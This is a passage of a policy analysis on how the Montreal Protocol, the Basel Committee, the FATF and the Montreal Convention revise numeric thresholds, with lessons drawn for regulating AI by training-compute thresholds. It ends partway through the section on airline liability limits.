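Farmers use methyl bromide to kill pests in soil and stored crops. The chemical entered the treaty through an amendment in 1992, which froze its use in developed countries at the 1991 level. Everything after that came by adjustment. In December 1995, according to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), the parties turned the freeze into a phase-out by 2010. Less than two years later they moved the end date to 2005, and the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) gives the new steps.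 For an invented country that used 1,000 tonnes in 1991, the yearly limits in tonnes were:

| Years | 1995 schedule | 1997 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | 1,000 | 750 |
| 2001–2002 | 750 | 500 |
| 2003–2004 | 750 | 300 |
| 2005–2009 | 500 | 0 |
| From 2010 | 0 | 0 |

From 1999 through 2009, the country could have used a total of 7,500 tonnes under the 1995 schedule. The 1997 adjustment reduced this by almost 60 percent, to 3,100 tonnes. The parties adopted the adjustment in September 1997, and it took effect on 5 June 1998, about seven months before the first new limit applied. An amendment adopted at the same meeting needed twenty ratifications and could not take effect before 1999.

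At the 1995 meeting, the parties also lowered methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential from 0.7 to 0.6, effective 1 January 1997. Each chemical in the treaty has an ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage that one tonne does to the ozone layer compared with one tonne of CFC-11, a common CFC. The depositary's notice gives the new figure without the science behind it.

The treaty states its limits in weighted tonnes:

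calculated level = tonnes × ozone-depleting potential

At the old value of 0.7, the invented country's 1991 use counts as 700 weighted tonnes, so a limit of 75 percent is 525 weighted tonnes, or 750 real tonnes. At the new value of 0.6, the 1991 use counts as 600 weighted tonnes and the limit is 450, which is still 750 real tonnes. The change did not affect how much methyl bromide the country could use, because the same value applies to the base year and methyl bromide is the only chemical in its annex. In a group of chemicals that share one limit, such as the CFCs, a new value would change how much of one a country could use in place of another.

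A compute threshold has no base year to offset a change in how compute is counted. If the parties decided to count fine-tuning, for example, some models would immediately exceed 10^25 FLOP even though the threshold had stayed the same. The parties would therefore have to use the same safeguards for revising the counting rule as for revising the threshold.

### Votes and loosened limits

The parties may never have needed to vote on an adjustment. None of the published adjustments or the depositary's notices mentions a vote, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the 2018 meeting adopted all 21 of its decisions without amendment. But these documents mostly give results, so they cannot rule out a vote at an earlier meeting. The possibility of a vote may still matter, because a government that knows the others can outvote it has more reason to compromise than one that can block any adjustment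 by refusing.

The parties have loosened a limit at least once. The 2007 schedule required developed countries to stop using HCFCs in 2020, except that until 2030 they could use up to 0.5 percent of their baseline to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2*, the panel on technology and economics found in 2018 that HCFCs were still needed in fire protection and a few other niche uses. The parties then opened the 0.5 percent allowance to existing fire equipment, rocket-engine manufacturing and sprays for treating burns. Under the Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*, they can also exempt any use they agree is essential, with no fixed ceiling. Developing countries will get similar terms from 2030. The amounts are small, but the procedure can loosen limits as well as tighten them, which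 would suit states that wanted a compute threshold to rise with the largest training runs.

Some adjustments that tightened limits also loosened other terms. In 1995 the parties allowed exemptions from the methyl bromide phase-out for "critical agricultural uses", and in 1997 they brought the phase-out date forward but dropped the word "agricultural". The 1990 schedule kept the yearly limit on CFC use unchanged from July 1991 to December 1992. Its cap of 150 percent of the 1986 level applied to that whole eighteen-month period.

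The parties grant exemptions through ordinary decisions, whose legal force litigants in the United States later disputed. In 2018 the parties still approved methyl bromide for Australian strawberry plants in 2020, fifteen years after the phase-out date. The exemptions probably made the strict dates easier to accept, since a government could agree to a full phase-out knowing that it could ask for an exemption if no alternative appeared.

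### Why it worked, and what AI lacks

The Montreal Protocol's procedure lets governments tighten limits without ratification, but they also had to want stricter limits. Several conditions made them more willing, though one treaty is not enough evidence to tell which conditions were necessary.

Stricter limits became much cheaper to meet once companies found substitutes for CFCs. In 1987 American firms had done some research on alternatives, but none was ready and all looked expensive. Where substitutes were still missing, as for rocket engines in 2018, the parties relaxed the rules. AI has no real equivalent. A more efficient algorithm lets a developer train with less computation, as a substitute lets a factory do without CFCs, but the resulting model may be just as dangerous. But a threshold that only triggers testing and reporting doesn't require developers to give anything up, so they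 need a substitute less than the chemical industry did.

Money helped developing countries to agree. Their 2007 adjustment for HCFCs sharply reduced how much they could use. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* set the old schedule, which froze their use from 2016 at its 2015 level and ended it in 2040. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 2007 in Montreal at the Nineteenth Meeting* (2007) based the new limits on average use in 2009 and 2010 and ended use in 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing. Suppose a country used an average of 1,000 tonnes a year in 2009 and 2010 and would have reached 1,500 by 2015. From 2016 to 2039, it could have used 36,000 tonnes under the old schedule but only 8,725, less than a quarter as much, under the new one.

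In return, the parties promised funding "stable and sufficient to meet all agreed incremental costs", according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*. Under the London Amendment, a developing country can report that it cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived, and the other parties cannot begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the matter. No comparable fund exists for AI. The need may be smaller, since companies that can pay for very large training runs can usually pay for testing too, but countries without such companies might still ask for something in return for joining.

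Trade rules made it costly to stay outside the Protocol. Parties had to ban imports of the chemicals it originally controlled from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. The London Amendment also treats a state as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted, so a member that refuses to ratify an amendment can lose trade too. Parties to a compute treaty could refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties, but they would find it harder to keep out trained models, which developers can copy across borders or offer over the internet.

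A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few firms to regulate. An AI threshold that covers only the largest models would also apply to few developers for now, but one tied to a fixed capability would reach many more as it fell. Cheating is also easier to detect with CFCs, because scientists can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 the scientific panel reported an unexpected rise in global emissions of CFC-11, years after the phase-out. Training a model leaves no such trace, so regulators mostly have to trust developers' own figures.

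The expert panels may be the hardest part to reproduce. The *International AI Safety Report* collects evidence for governments, but no treaty requires states to base a threshold on it. A panel on AI would also have much less evidence to work from. The ozone parties changed methyl bromide's value by about 14 percent, whereas published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 3-fold to 60-fold. To narrow that range, the panel would need figures on training compute that companies now keep secret, so a treaty would have to give it the right to obtain them.

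## How does the Basel Committee recalibrate bank capital rules that have no legal force?

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that agrees on how much capital banks should have. Capital is money a bank has raised from shareholders or kept from past profits, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors. The Committee's standards are not binding, so each jurisdiction has to write them into its own law. This avoids ratification, but changing domestic law can be very slow. One limit the Committee agreed in December 2017 took effect in the EU only in 2025, and the United States still had no final rule in December 2026.

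### A committee without legal powers

The Committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page from Poland's financial regulator, KNF. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance of Banking* points out that the Committee is not an international organisation and that its charter is not a treaty. Under the charter, the Committee's decisions have no legal force (Basel Committee 2018). Members generally meet three times a year and decide by consensus. For major decisions they also seek the endorsement of an oversight group of central bank governors and heads of supervision.

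By joining, members commit to apply each standard at home by a date the Committee sets, and to let other members review their rules. The standards are minimum requirements, so a member may be stricter. A member that cannot copy a standard exactly should come as close as it can. Banks have no duty to follow a standard until their own jurisdiction adopts it. European Sources Online explains that in the EU this means changing the Capital Requirements Regulation and its accompanying directive.

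### How the members arrived at 72.5 percent

Recalibration means changing the numbers in a standard while keeping its structure. The 2017 output floor was a new limit rather than a recalibration, but the Committee's members had to agree on its level by the same procedure they use to recalibrate existing ones.

A bank's capital requirement is a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Many banks use fixed weights from the Committee's standardised approaches. Supervisors allow some, mostly large ones, to estimate the risks with internal models, which usually give a lower total. After the financial crisis of 2008, investors and others lost faith in these figures. The reforms in the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) aimed to reduce the excessive variation between banks. The output floor limits how far a model can lower the total:

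risk-weighted assets = the larger of the modelled total and 72.5% of the standardised total

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standardised approaches and €60 billion under its own models. The floor is 72.5 percent of the standardised figure, so the bank must use €72.5 billion. If its capital requirement is 10 percent, it needs €7.25 billion of capital instead of €6 billion. The Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* notes that using models can therefore reduce a bank's requirement by at most 27.5 percent compared with the standardised approaches.

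The Committee began proposing and consulting on the package in 2014, according to EY's *Basel IV* (2018). The Committee's charter requires public consultation on every standard. Outsiders normally have 90 days to comment, or 45 on a technical amendment, and the Committee generally publishes their comments.

The Committee also ran a quantitative impact study, in which supervisors use data from banks to calculate how a proposed rule would affect those banks. *Revised Basel output floor to bind 41% of European banks* reports that the floor, set at 72.5 percent, would be the binding constraint for 41 percent of the European banks in the sample, 6 percent of those in the Americas, and 34 percent of those elsewhere.

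These figures help explain the dispute. *Europe's next chore* recounts that American negotiators insisted on a floor. Few of their banks stood to lose much from it, while European supervisors would have to impose it on two in five of the banks studied. The level of the floor became the main focus of the negotiations, according to BBVA Research's *Financial Regulation* (2017), and was the last issue the governors settled. An impact study can show how many banks a floor would affect, but the members still had to negotiate how many was acceptable.

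The governors endorsed the package on 7 December 2017. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* announced that the new standards would start on 1 January 2022 and phase in over five years. The long transition gave the most affected banks time to raise capital and probably made the floor easier for their supervisors to accept.

The Committee's members discussed for nearly three years whether banks should hold more capital against government bonds, but they could not agree. Most members did not want a change for the time being, according to BBVA Research (2017), so the Committee published a discussion paper and left the rule unchanged.

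### Agreed dates and actual dates

| | Start of the new rules | Full output floor |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed in 2017 | 1 January 2022 | 2027 |
| Revised because of Covid-19 | 1 January 2023 | 2028 |
| EU | 1 January 2025, without the market-risk rules | By 2033 |
| UK | 1 January 2027, with one part a year later | 1 January 2030 |
| United States | No final rule by 1 December 2026 | No general floor in the current proposal |

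The EU will apply the full floor later because its transition is longer, running to 2032 according to Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework*. The Commission also twice postponed the rules on market risk (the risk of losses on securities and other traded assets), moving the start from 2025 to 2027. The commissioner responsible said the first delay was for "a level playing field", according to Banking Exchange's *EU delays key part of Basel reforms*. Large European banks had argued that they would otherwise be at a disadvantage to American and British ones. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year the market risk* (2025) gives much the same reason for the second delay, that other major jurisdictions were late.

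The British authorities had first planned to start in 2025. That year they too put off the start by another year to see what the United States would do, as JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026* reports. They published final rules in January 2026. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) adds that British banks can keep their existing market-risk models until 2028, in case the UK wants to align with the American rules.

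American agencies welcomed the 2017 package but promised only to consider how to apply it, according to Davis Polk (2017). In July 2023 they published a proposal that would have raised capital requirements at the affected banks by an estimated 16 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). After what Debevoise (2026) calls a significant backlash, the agencies issued a new proposal in March 2026. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a final vote that month, as Schroeder reported in *Bowman* (2026).

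The new American proposal has no general floor of 72.5 percent, although American negotiators had insisted on one. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, warns against treating this as a precedent for Europe. The American proposal would remove most internal models for credit risk and operational risk, so a floor would have much less to limit. CEPS also finds no evidence that capital requirements have held back lending in the euro area.

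European governments may nevertheless reopen the question. The Commission plans a banking law for early 2027 that would adapt international standards to the EU's economy, according to ECO's *Bruxelas prepara “pacote legislativo abrangente” para reforçar banca europeia* (2026). France's regulator wants permanent changes to the output floor, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands resist them, according to Wilkes's *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* (2026). Walker's *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (2025) puts the average increase in banks' risk-weighted assets under the full floor at 8 percent by 2033. Of the options for reform, making the transitional relief permanent would reduce that increase most, according to Walker's *Rewriting the output floor* (2026).

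### What peer review can do

The Committee checks national rules through its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. Officials from other members compare a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text and publish grades. In 2014 they graded the EU's rules materially non-compliant overall and US rules largely compliant. These reviews covered earlier standards and did not assess the output floor.

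Reviewers sometimes found the standards ambiguous, according to NCAER's *Basel Committee at 50*. The Committee could then learn where its text needed work. But some jurisdictions complained that the assessments were too mechanical. A poor grade also carries no formal penalty, whereas the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists countries that fall short in its evaluations. About 70 percent of member jurisdictions had implemented the 2017 package by May 2025 or were about to, but the United States and the UK were not among them.

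### Was it faster than a treaty?

The Basel Committee's output floor has been slow to take effect, even though it needed no ratification. The EU took just over seven years from agreement to first application, and the UK will have taken nine. The Montreal Protocol's London and Beijing Amendments, which needed ratification, took effect in a little over two years. Over seven years, even if algorithmic efficiency only tripled each year, a compute threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability would have to fall by a factor of about 2,000.

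The comparison is harsh on the Committee, because the floor was part of a large package that also rewrote the rules on credit, operational and market risk. Changing a single compute threshold would require far less drafting. But drafting caused little of the later delay. Governments waited because their banks compete with banks elsewhere, and each postponement gave other governments a reason to delay too. AI developers also compete across borders, so a government that lowered its threshold on time would hear the same complaint from them about foreign competition.

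Domestic rule-making also gives companies a second chance to oppose a number they could not block internationally. American banks and trade associations campaigned against the 2023 proposal. The advocacy group Better Markets has since sued Bowman, alleging that she met secretly with the heads of large banks to manipulate the new rules. The Federal Reserve has asked the court to dismiss the suit as premature because the rules are not final (Perera 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

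The Basel Committee's charter favours members from countries whose banking sectors matter to global financial stability. Supervisors from other countries can comment on drafts and join working groups as observers, but they have no part in the final consensus, even though many of them apply the standards. A compute committee limited to states with large AI developers would likewise need agreement from fewer states. Countries that only use the models would have to accept the committee's threshold or set their own. They would not have the separate majority vote that protects developing countries under the Montreal Protocol.

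The Committee's use of data is easier to recommend. Before agreeing on a compute threshold, states could ask developers for the training compute of their recent and planned models, then count how many models each proposed threshold would cover. They would then know how much work each regulator would have and which countries' developers would be burdened.

### A score that can fall while a bank grows

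Another Committee standard avoids much of this trouble because its threshold adjusts automatically. It identifies global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the whole financial system, and requires them to hold extra capital. Supervisors score each bank on twelve indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, links to other institutions, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity.

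For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large international banks. They express the weighted average of these shares in basis points, or hundredths of a percent:

score = 10,000 × weighted average of the bank's shares

A bank that scores 130 or more, equal to 1.3 percent of the total, counts as systemically important, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026). The Committee reviews the scoring method from time to time and revised it in 2018.

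Take an invented bank that has the same share of every indicator:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's activity | €1.4 trillion | €1.54 trillion |
| Total for the sample | €100 trillion | €125 trillion |
| Score | 140 | 123 |

The bank has grown by 10 percent, but the sample has grown by 25 percent, so the bank drops below the cut-off. If supervisors had kept dividing by the first year's total, its score would have risen to 154.

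American banks that reach 130 on the relative score must also calculate a second score, which divides most of their figures by fixed amounts based on global totals from 2012 and 2013. Each score produces a capital surcharge, and the higher one applies. The eight American banks subject to this rule grew rapidly from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024. Their combined relative scores fell by 3 percent over that period, while their fixed-amount scores rose by 18 percent. The Federal Reserve attributes part of this rise to growth in the economy and the banking system, without a matching increase in risk.

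The Federal Reserve promised in 2015 to periodically review the fixed amounts behind its capital surcharge on the largest banks, but they have not changed since. It now proposes to divide the coefficients based on them by 1.2, and then adjust them each year for growth in the American economy. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues argue in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* that this is too little, because the economy has grown by 91 percent in nominal terms since 2012. They calculate that a full correction would reduce the average surcharge from 2.7 to 1.7 percent, compared with 2.3 percent under the proposal. They write for the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, so they have an interest in a lower surcharge. But both sides agree that the fixed amounts made the surcharge stricter over time, although no one had decided to tighten it.

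### A relative threshold for compute

States could define a compute threshold in the same way, as a share of the computation used in all known large training runs over a set period, such as the past two years. This would be a form of frontier-tracking rule. If there were one run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and ten of 10^26 FLOP, the total would be 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a 5 percent cut-off would put the threshold at 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

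The threshold would rise without a meeting as training runs grew. It would also limit the regulators' workload. Since the shares add up to 100 percent, at most twenty models could reach 5 percent, and twenty is the top of the range that Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to cover.

A threshold based on a pooled total is also harder for one company to distort than one tied to the largest run. If the developer of the largest model in the example concealed it, the pooled threshold would drop by a third, to 5 × 10^25. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known run would drop by 80 percent, from 5 × 10^25 to 10^25.

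Under a relative compute threshold, however, a developer could not tell before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on its rivals' runs. The Federal Reserve avoided a similar problem in 2015 by choosing fixed amounts, so that a bank's score would depend only on its own activity and the bank could plan its capital. Regulators could publish the compute threshold in advance, using the previous year's total. But if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that threshold would be less than a quarter of the up-to-date one, and far more than twenty models might exceed it.

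Models would also drop out quickly because, unlike a bank, which can grow along with the sample, a finished model's training compute stays the same unless its developer trains it further. At the same growth rate, a model with twice the cut-off compute would fall below the cut-off in less than six months, perhaps while millions of people were still using it. States could prevent this by deciding a model's status once, at the end of training, and keeping the resulting duties in place until a regulator lifted them.

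A more basic objection is that the score is relative, which does not suit some dangers from AI. The Federal Reserve describes systemic risk as "inherently a relative concept", since a bank matters less to a larger economy. But a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon does not become safer because other companies have trained larger models. If every developer increased its training compute tenfold, each developer's share would stay the same and no additional model would come under the rules.

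Any such threshold would also need reliable totals. American banks with at least $100 billion in assets report their figures to the Federal Reserve every quarter. The Federal Reserve still worries that some banks temporarily reduce their activity at year-end to lower their scores, so it proposes averaging several indicators over the year. For AI, regulators would first have to require developers to report every large training run, including those for models they never release.

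## Why have the FATF's money thresholds changed so little?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Several of its standards apply only above a fixed sum, such as $15,000, and these sums have stayed the same while prices have risen. Inflation makes a money threshold stricter, since each year it covers transactions that are smaller in real terms. Officials who want wide coverage therefore have little reason to revise it, and a state that wants an even lower threshold can adopt one on its own. An unchanged compute threshold instead becomes less strict, because the models below it become more capable each year.

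### A voluntary standard with a public list

The G7 countries founded the FATF in 1989. It has about 40 members, most of them states. Their officials meet in a plenary three times a year and adopt changes by consensus. Like the Basel Committee's standards, the FATF's recommendations are not legally binding. FATF (2012) says that countries "cannot all take identical measures" because their legal and financial systems differ, so each should adapt the standard to its own circumstances.

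The plenary changes the text often. The FATF's record lists twenty amendments between February 2013 and February 2025, on subjects as varied as asset recovery and company ownership, but no change to an existing money threshold. Since the plenary can amend the text this often, slow procedure cannot be the reason the thresholds have changed so little.

States comply largely because the FATF checks whether they do and publishes the results. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries grade a state's laws against each of the 40 recommendations and separately judge how well its system works in practice. Regional bodies run the same evaluations for non-members, so the standards reach more than 200 jurisdictions, most of which have no vote in the plenary.

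The FATF gives a country with serious weaknesses time to correct them. If the country fails to correct them, the FATF may put it on a public "grey list" and monitor its progress against an agreed plan. The FATF puts the countries it considers most dangerous, such as North Korea and Iran, on a "black list" and calls on all states to take extra precautions against them. Foreign banks examine customers from listed countries more closely, which makes payments slower and more expensive. A government therefore has a financial reason to comply even if it never agreed to the standard.

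States sharing a compute threshold could copy this arrangement, for instance by having chip exporters and cloud companies run extra checks on customers from listed countries. But the FATF lists countries for broad failures, so setting one threshold at the wrong level is unlikely to put a country on either list.

### What happens above each threshold

The main thresholds are these. The FATF treats a dollar and a euro as equal, whatever the exchange rate.

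| Activity | Threshold (USD/EUR) | Year set | Duty above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off transactions at banks and other financial institutions | 15,000 | 2003 | Identify the customer and verify the identity |
| Casino transactions | 3,000 | 2003 | The same |
| Wire transfers | 1,000 | 2005 | Send fuller information about the payer and recipient with the payment |
| One-off virtual-asset transactions, such as in cryptocurrency | 1,000 | 2019 | Identify the customer and verify the identity |

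The first threshold concerns people without an account, because banks must identify all their account holders anyway. If a tourist exchanges $16,000 in cash at a bank, the bank has to check who she is. If she exchanges $14,000, the FATF standard doesn't require a check unless the bank suspects a crime. Because suspicion triggers the check at any amount, an outdated threshold is less dangerous. The European Commission has a similar safeguard for AI, since it can classify a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute.

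The wire-transfer threshold is an exception. The FATF first let states set it as high as $3,000, then lowered the maximum to $1,000 in 2005. It has therefore deliberately tightened at least one threshold, in addition to the tightening that inflation causes.

### What inflation has done to them

To express an old threshold in today's money, multiply it by the rise in prices since the year it was set:

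value today = original amount × (price index today / price index then)

American consumer prices in 2026 are about 1.8 times their 2003 level, so the $15,000 threshold would have to be about $27,000 to cover the same transactions as when the FATF set it. The table gives approximate results of the same calculation for the other dollar amounts, including two from American law.

| Threshold | Set in | Equivalent in 2026 |
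|---|---|---|
| FATF, one-off transactions: $15,000 | 2003 | $27,000 |
| FATF, casinos: $3,000 | 2003 | $5,400 |
| FATF, wire transfers: $1,000 | 2005 | $1,700 |
| US, transfers: $3,000 | 1995 | $6,500 |
| US, cash reports: $10,000 | Early 1970s | $80,000 |

The threshold in the last row has lost the most value to inflation. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American financial institutions must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. That sum would have bought two new cars in the early 1970s, but today it would buy a used one. Institutions now file around 20 million of these reports a year, most of them on transactions that, adjusted for inflation, would have been too small to report at the start.

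After half a century, Congress has begun to consider a change. A bill that Senators Kennedy and Scott introduced in October 2025 would raise the threshold for cash reports to $30,000, according to the Office of Senator Kennedy's *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025). It would also raise the thresholds for reporting suspicious transactions from $2,000 to $3,000 and from $5,000 to $10,000. The bill, the U.S. Congress' *STREAMLINE Act*, would give the Treasury 180 days to raise the cash threshold. After that, the Treasury would adjust all the amounts for inflation every five years (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). After inflation, a $30,000 threshold would still be worth less than half as much as the original.

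The bill went to committee the day the senators introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025). In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel that the administration was moving towards looser reporting rules, according to Hill's *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury might also consider how long a bank has known a customer.

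Less than two weeks earlier, the same department had renewed a much stricter threshold near the Mexican border. Its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) requires money-transfer and currency-exchange businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) explains that each order lasts at most 180 days, though FinCEN can renew it. The current order expires on 1 March 2027.

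The two policies are compatible because the Treasury can relax a national rule that produces many routine reports while asking for more reports where it suspects drug cartels are moving cash. States could give AI regulators a similar power to lower a compute threshold for a few months, say after a sudden gain in algorithmic efficiency. The lower threshold would lapse unless governments renewed it, so they might be more willing to let regulators act without a full negotiation.

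### Who complains when a threshold drifts

A compute threshold becomes outdated much faster than a money threshold. Inflation took about 23 years to cut the real value of the FATF's $15,000 threshold by a factor of 1.8. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by the same factor in a little over six months. Adjusting every five years, as the American bill proposes, would raise a money threshold by about 16 percent at 3 percent inflation. Over the same period, a compute threshold tied to a fixed capability would have to fall by a factor of 243.

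Money and compute thresholds also differ in who pushes to revise them. When inflation makes a money threshold stricter, banks have to file more reports, and they can show legislators what this costs. Developers have no reason to ask for a lower compute threshold, because they escape duties as better algorithms make the existing one looser. The public may not know that their models exist.

Developers do have a reason to complain about the other kind of drift, since growing training runs push more models over a fixed threshold each year, much as inflation pushes more cash transactions over $10,000. States should therefore expect most of the lobbying to be for a higher threshold. That is the wrong change if they want to keep catching the same capability, so officials will have to check for themselves whether models with that capability are falling below the threshold.

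### States may go lower, and some stay higher

FATF standards are a minimum, so each money threshold is the highest a state may set. The EU sets lower thresholds in several cases. It has used 15,000 for one-off transactions since its first money-laundering directive in 1991, but a new regulation reduces this to €10,000 from July 2027. Its gambling threshold is €2,000, compared with the FATF's 3,000. For crypto-asset transfers, it requires information about the sender and recipient at any amount.

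The FATF's shared thresholds rarely change partly because governments can adopt lower ones on their own, so those that most want a stricter rule have less need to reopen the shared text. A government that wants a higher threshold, however, needs the whole plenary to agree.

A minimum standard would work less well for compute. A bank that serves local customers cannot easily move to escape a low national threshold, but an AI developer may be able to train its model abroad. A state that wanted a lower threshold would therefore still need other states to lower theirs.

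The United States is an example of a powerful member not following a change. Its Travel Rule requires financial institutions to pass on information about transfers of $3,000 or more. That threshold was within the FATF's original maximum, but it has been three times the maximum since the FATF lowered the limit to $1,000 in 2005. The FATF has never put the United States on either of its lists.

In 2020 the US agency FinCEN proposed lowering its Travel Rule threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad. It and the Federal Reserve also proposed the same threshold for the records that institutions must keep on these transfers. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that the agencies received nearly 3,000 comments, many with similar form-letter wording. Some commenters warned that costs would rise for small institutions and that people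 sending money to their families would turn to services with less oversight. Others thought that inflation since 1995 justified raising the threshold.

FinCEN announced in November 2026 that it had withdrawn the plan, which *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* (Keely, 2026) calls controversial. The agencies cited the time that had passed and changes in cryptocurrency markets and law. The threshold was still $3,000 after six years in which some people asked for a lower number and others for a higher one.

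### The 2025 revision kept the number and changed the duties

In June 2025 the FATF revised Recommendation 16, its standard on the information that accompanies payments. It wanted to keep up with new payment methods and types of company, and to make fraud and errors easier to detect. *FATF Updates* (2025), from Malta's financial intelligence unit (FIAU), reports that the final text followed two public consultations.

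The threshold stayed at 1,000, but the duties on payments above it grew. The standard information for cross-border payments between individuals is now the sender's name, address and date of birth (FATF, 2025). Mondaq's *FATF revises AML standards for certain funds transfers* notes that a national identity number is no longer part of the minimum, and that the year of birth is enough if the full date is unavailable. The minimum information for domestic payments did not change.

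The recipient's bank also has to guard against payments reaching the wrong person. According to Mayer Brown (2025), it must use at least one of three methods: compare the name with the account number, continuously monitor accounts and transactions, or check the recipient's details against previously validated information. The choice lets banks with different systems meet the same standard.

Card purchases of goods and services are still exempt from the full requirements, though the FATF has clarified what counts as such a purchase (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). This definition probably matters more to the card industry than the threshold does. If a compute treaty exempted some kinds of training, such as academic research, the definition of the exemption would also matter more than the threshold, because a developer would gain more by qualifying as exempt than by shrinking a training run to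 stay under it.

States have until the end of 2030 to apply the changes, five and a half years after the plenary agreed on them. The FATF was still consulting on guidance in June 2026 (FATF, 2026). Much of the five and a half years is for banks and payment companies to change the messages they exchange. A new compute threshold would not require similar work if the counting rule stayed the same, because developers would only compare the same total with a different number. States could set short deadlines for changes to the number and longer ones for new duties.

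### When a large transaction becomes several small ones

Any fixed threshold gives people a reason to divide a large transaction into smaller ones. Someone who wants to move $24,000 without an identity check could make three payments of $8,000. Under the FATF's rule on linked transactions, banks must add together transactions that appear to be linked and compare the total with the threshold. In the United States, deliberately splitting cash transactions to avoid a report is a crime even if the money is legal. FinCEN also encourages businesses near the border to report transactions that seem designed to stay below the temporary $1,000 threshold.

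The rule depends on what each business knows. A bank can add up a customer's payments at its own branches, but usually doesn't know about those at other banks. Cloud companies would have the same difficulty if they tallied each customer's chip-hours, as Egan and Heim propose. A developer that divided its training among three companies could stay below the warning level at each and go unnoticed unless the companies or a regulator combined their figures.

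Developers could also split the training itself. Suppose one company trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, then two affiliates each continue its training with another 4 × 10^24. No stage reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the training totals 1.2 × 10^25. A linked-training rule would count every stage that contributed to the model, whichever company carried it out.

Such links should be easier to establish than links between cash payments, because each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced. The later developer knows it is building on an existing model but may not know how much computation went into that model. The original developer would therefore have to pass on the computation total with the model, much as a bank passes on the sender's details with a payment.

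## Which treaties change numbers by formula or by silence?

The FATF lets inflation tighten its thresholds, but the Montreal Convention of 1999, an air travel treaty unrelated to the Montreal Protocol on ozone, corrects for inflation automatically. It sets what airlines owe when a passenger dies or is injured, and every five years its depositary recalculates the amounts from consumer prices, a method known as indexation. Two shipping treaties leave the new number to a vote. Under all three treaties, the change takes effect unless enough governments object. This procedure works well for routine changes, but in 2025 governments fought over whether to use it for a plan to charge ships for their greenhouse-gas emissions.

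### Airline liability: a formula with a veto

Under the older Warsaw Convention, governments could raise the limits on airline liability only by negotiating an amendment. IISTL's *The new liability limits of the Montreal Convention 1999 take effect* (2019) explains that the negotiations took a long time because states disagreed about how much a human life was worth, so the limits became outdated.

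Article 24 of the Montreal Convention removes that negotiation. The depositary is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. At each five-year review, ICAO works out how much prices have risen since the last revision. It uses the official consumer price indices of the states whose currencies make up the Special Drawing Right (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, in which the convention states its limits. If the rise exceeds 10 percent, ICAO notifies the parties of new limits:

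new limit = old limit × (1 + inflation since the last revision)

The new limits take effect six months later, unless a majority of the parties register disapproval within the first three months. In that case, the parties meet to decide. A third of the parties can also ask for an early revision once inflation has passed 30 percent.

The limit for death or injury has changed three times. Up to the limit, an airline must pay for proven damage even if it was not at fault. Above it, the airline can avoid paying the excess by showing it was not negligent.

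| Review | Inflation factor | Limit (SDR) | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | | 100,000 | 2003 |
| First | 13.1% | 113,100 | 30 December 2009 |
| Second | No increase needed | 113,100 | |
| Third | 13.9% | 128,821 | 28 December 2019 |
| Fourth | 17.9% | 151,880 | 28 December 2024 |

The first three reviews appear in an ICAO letter reproduced by IATA, the airlines' trade association. EU Monitor gives the factor for the fourth. ICAO valued the latest limit at about $202,500 in *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024).

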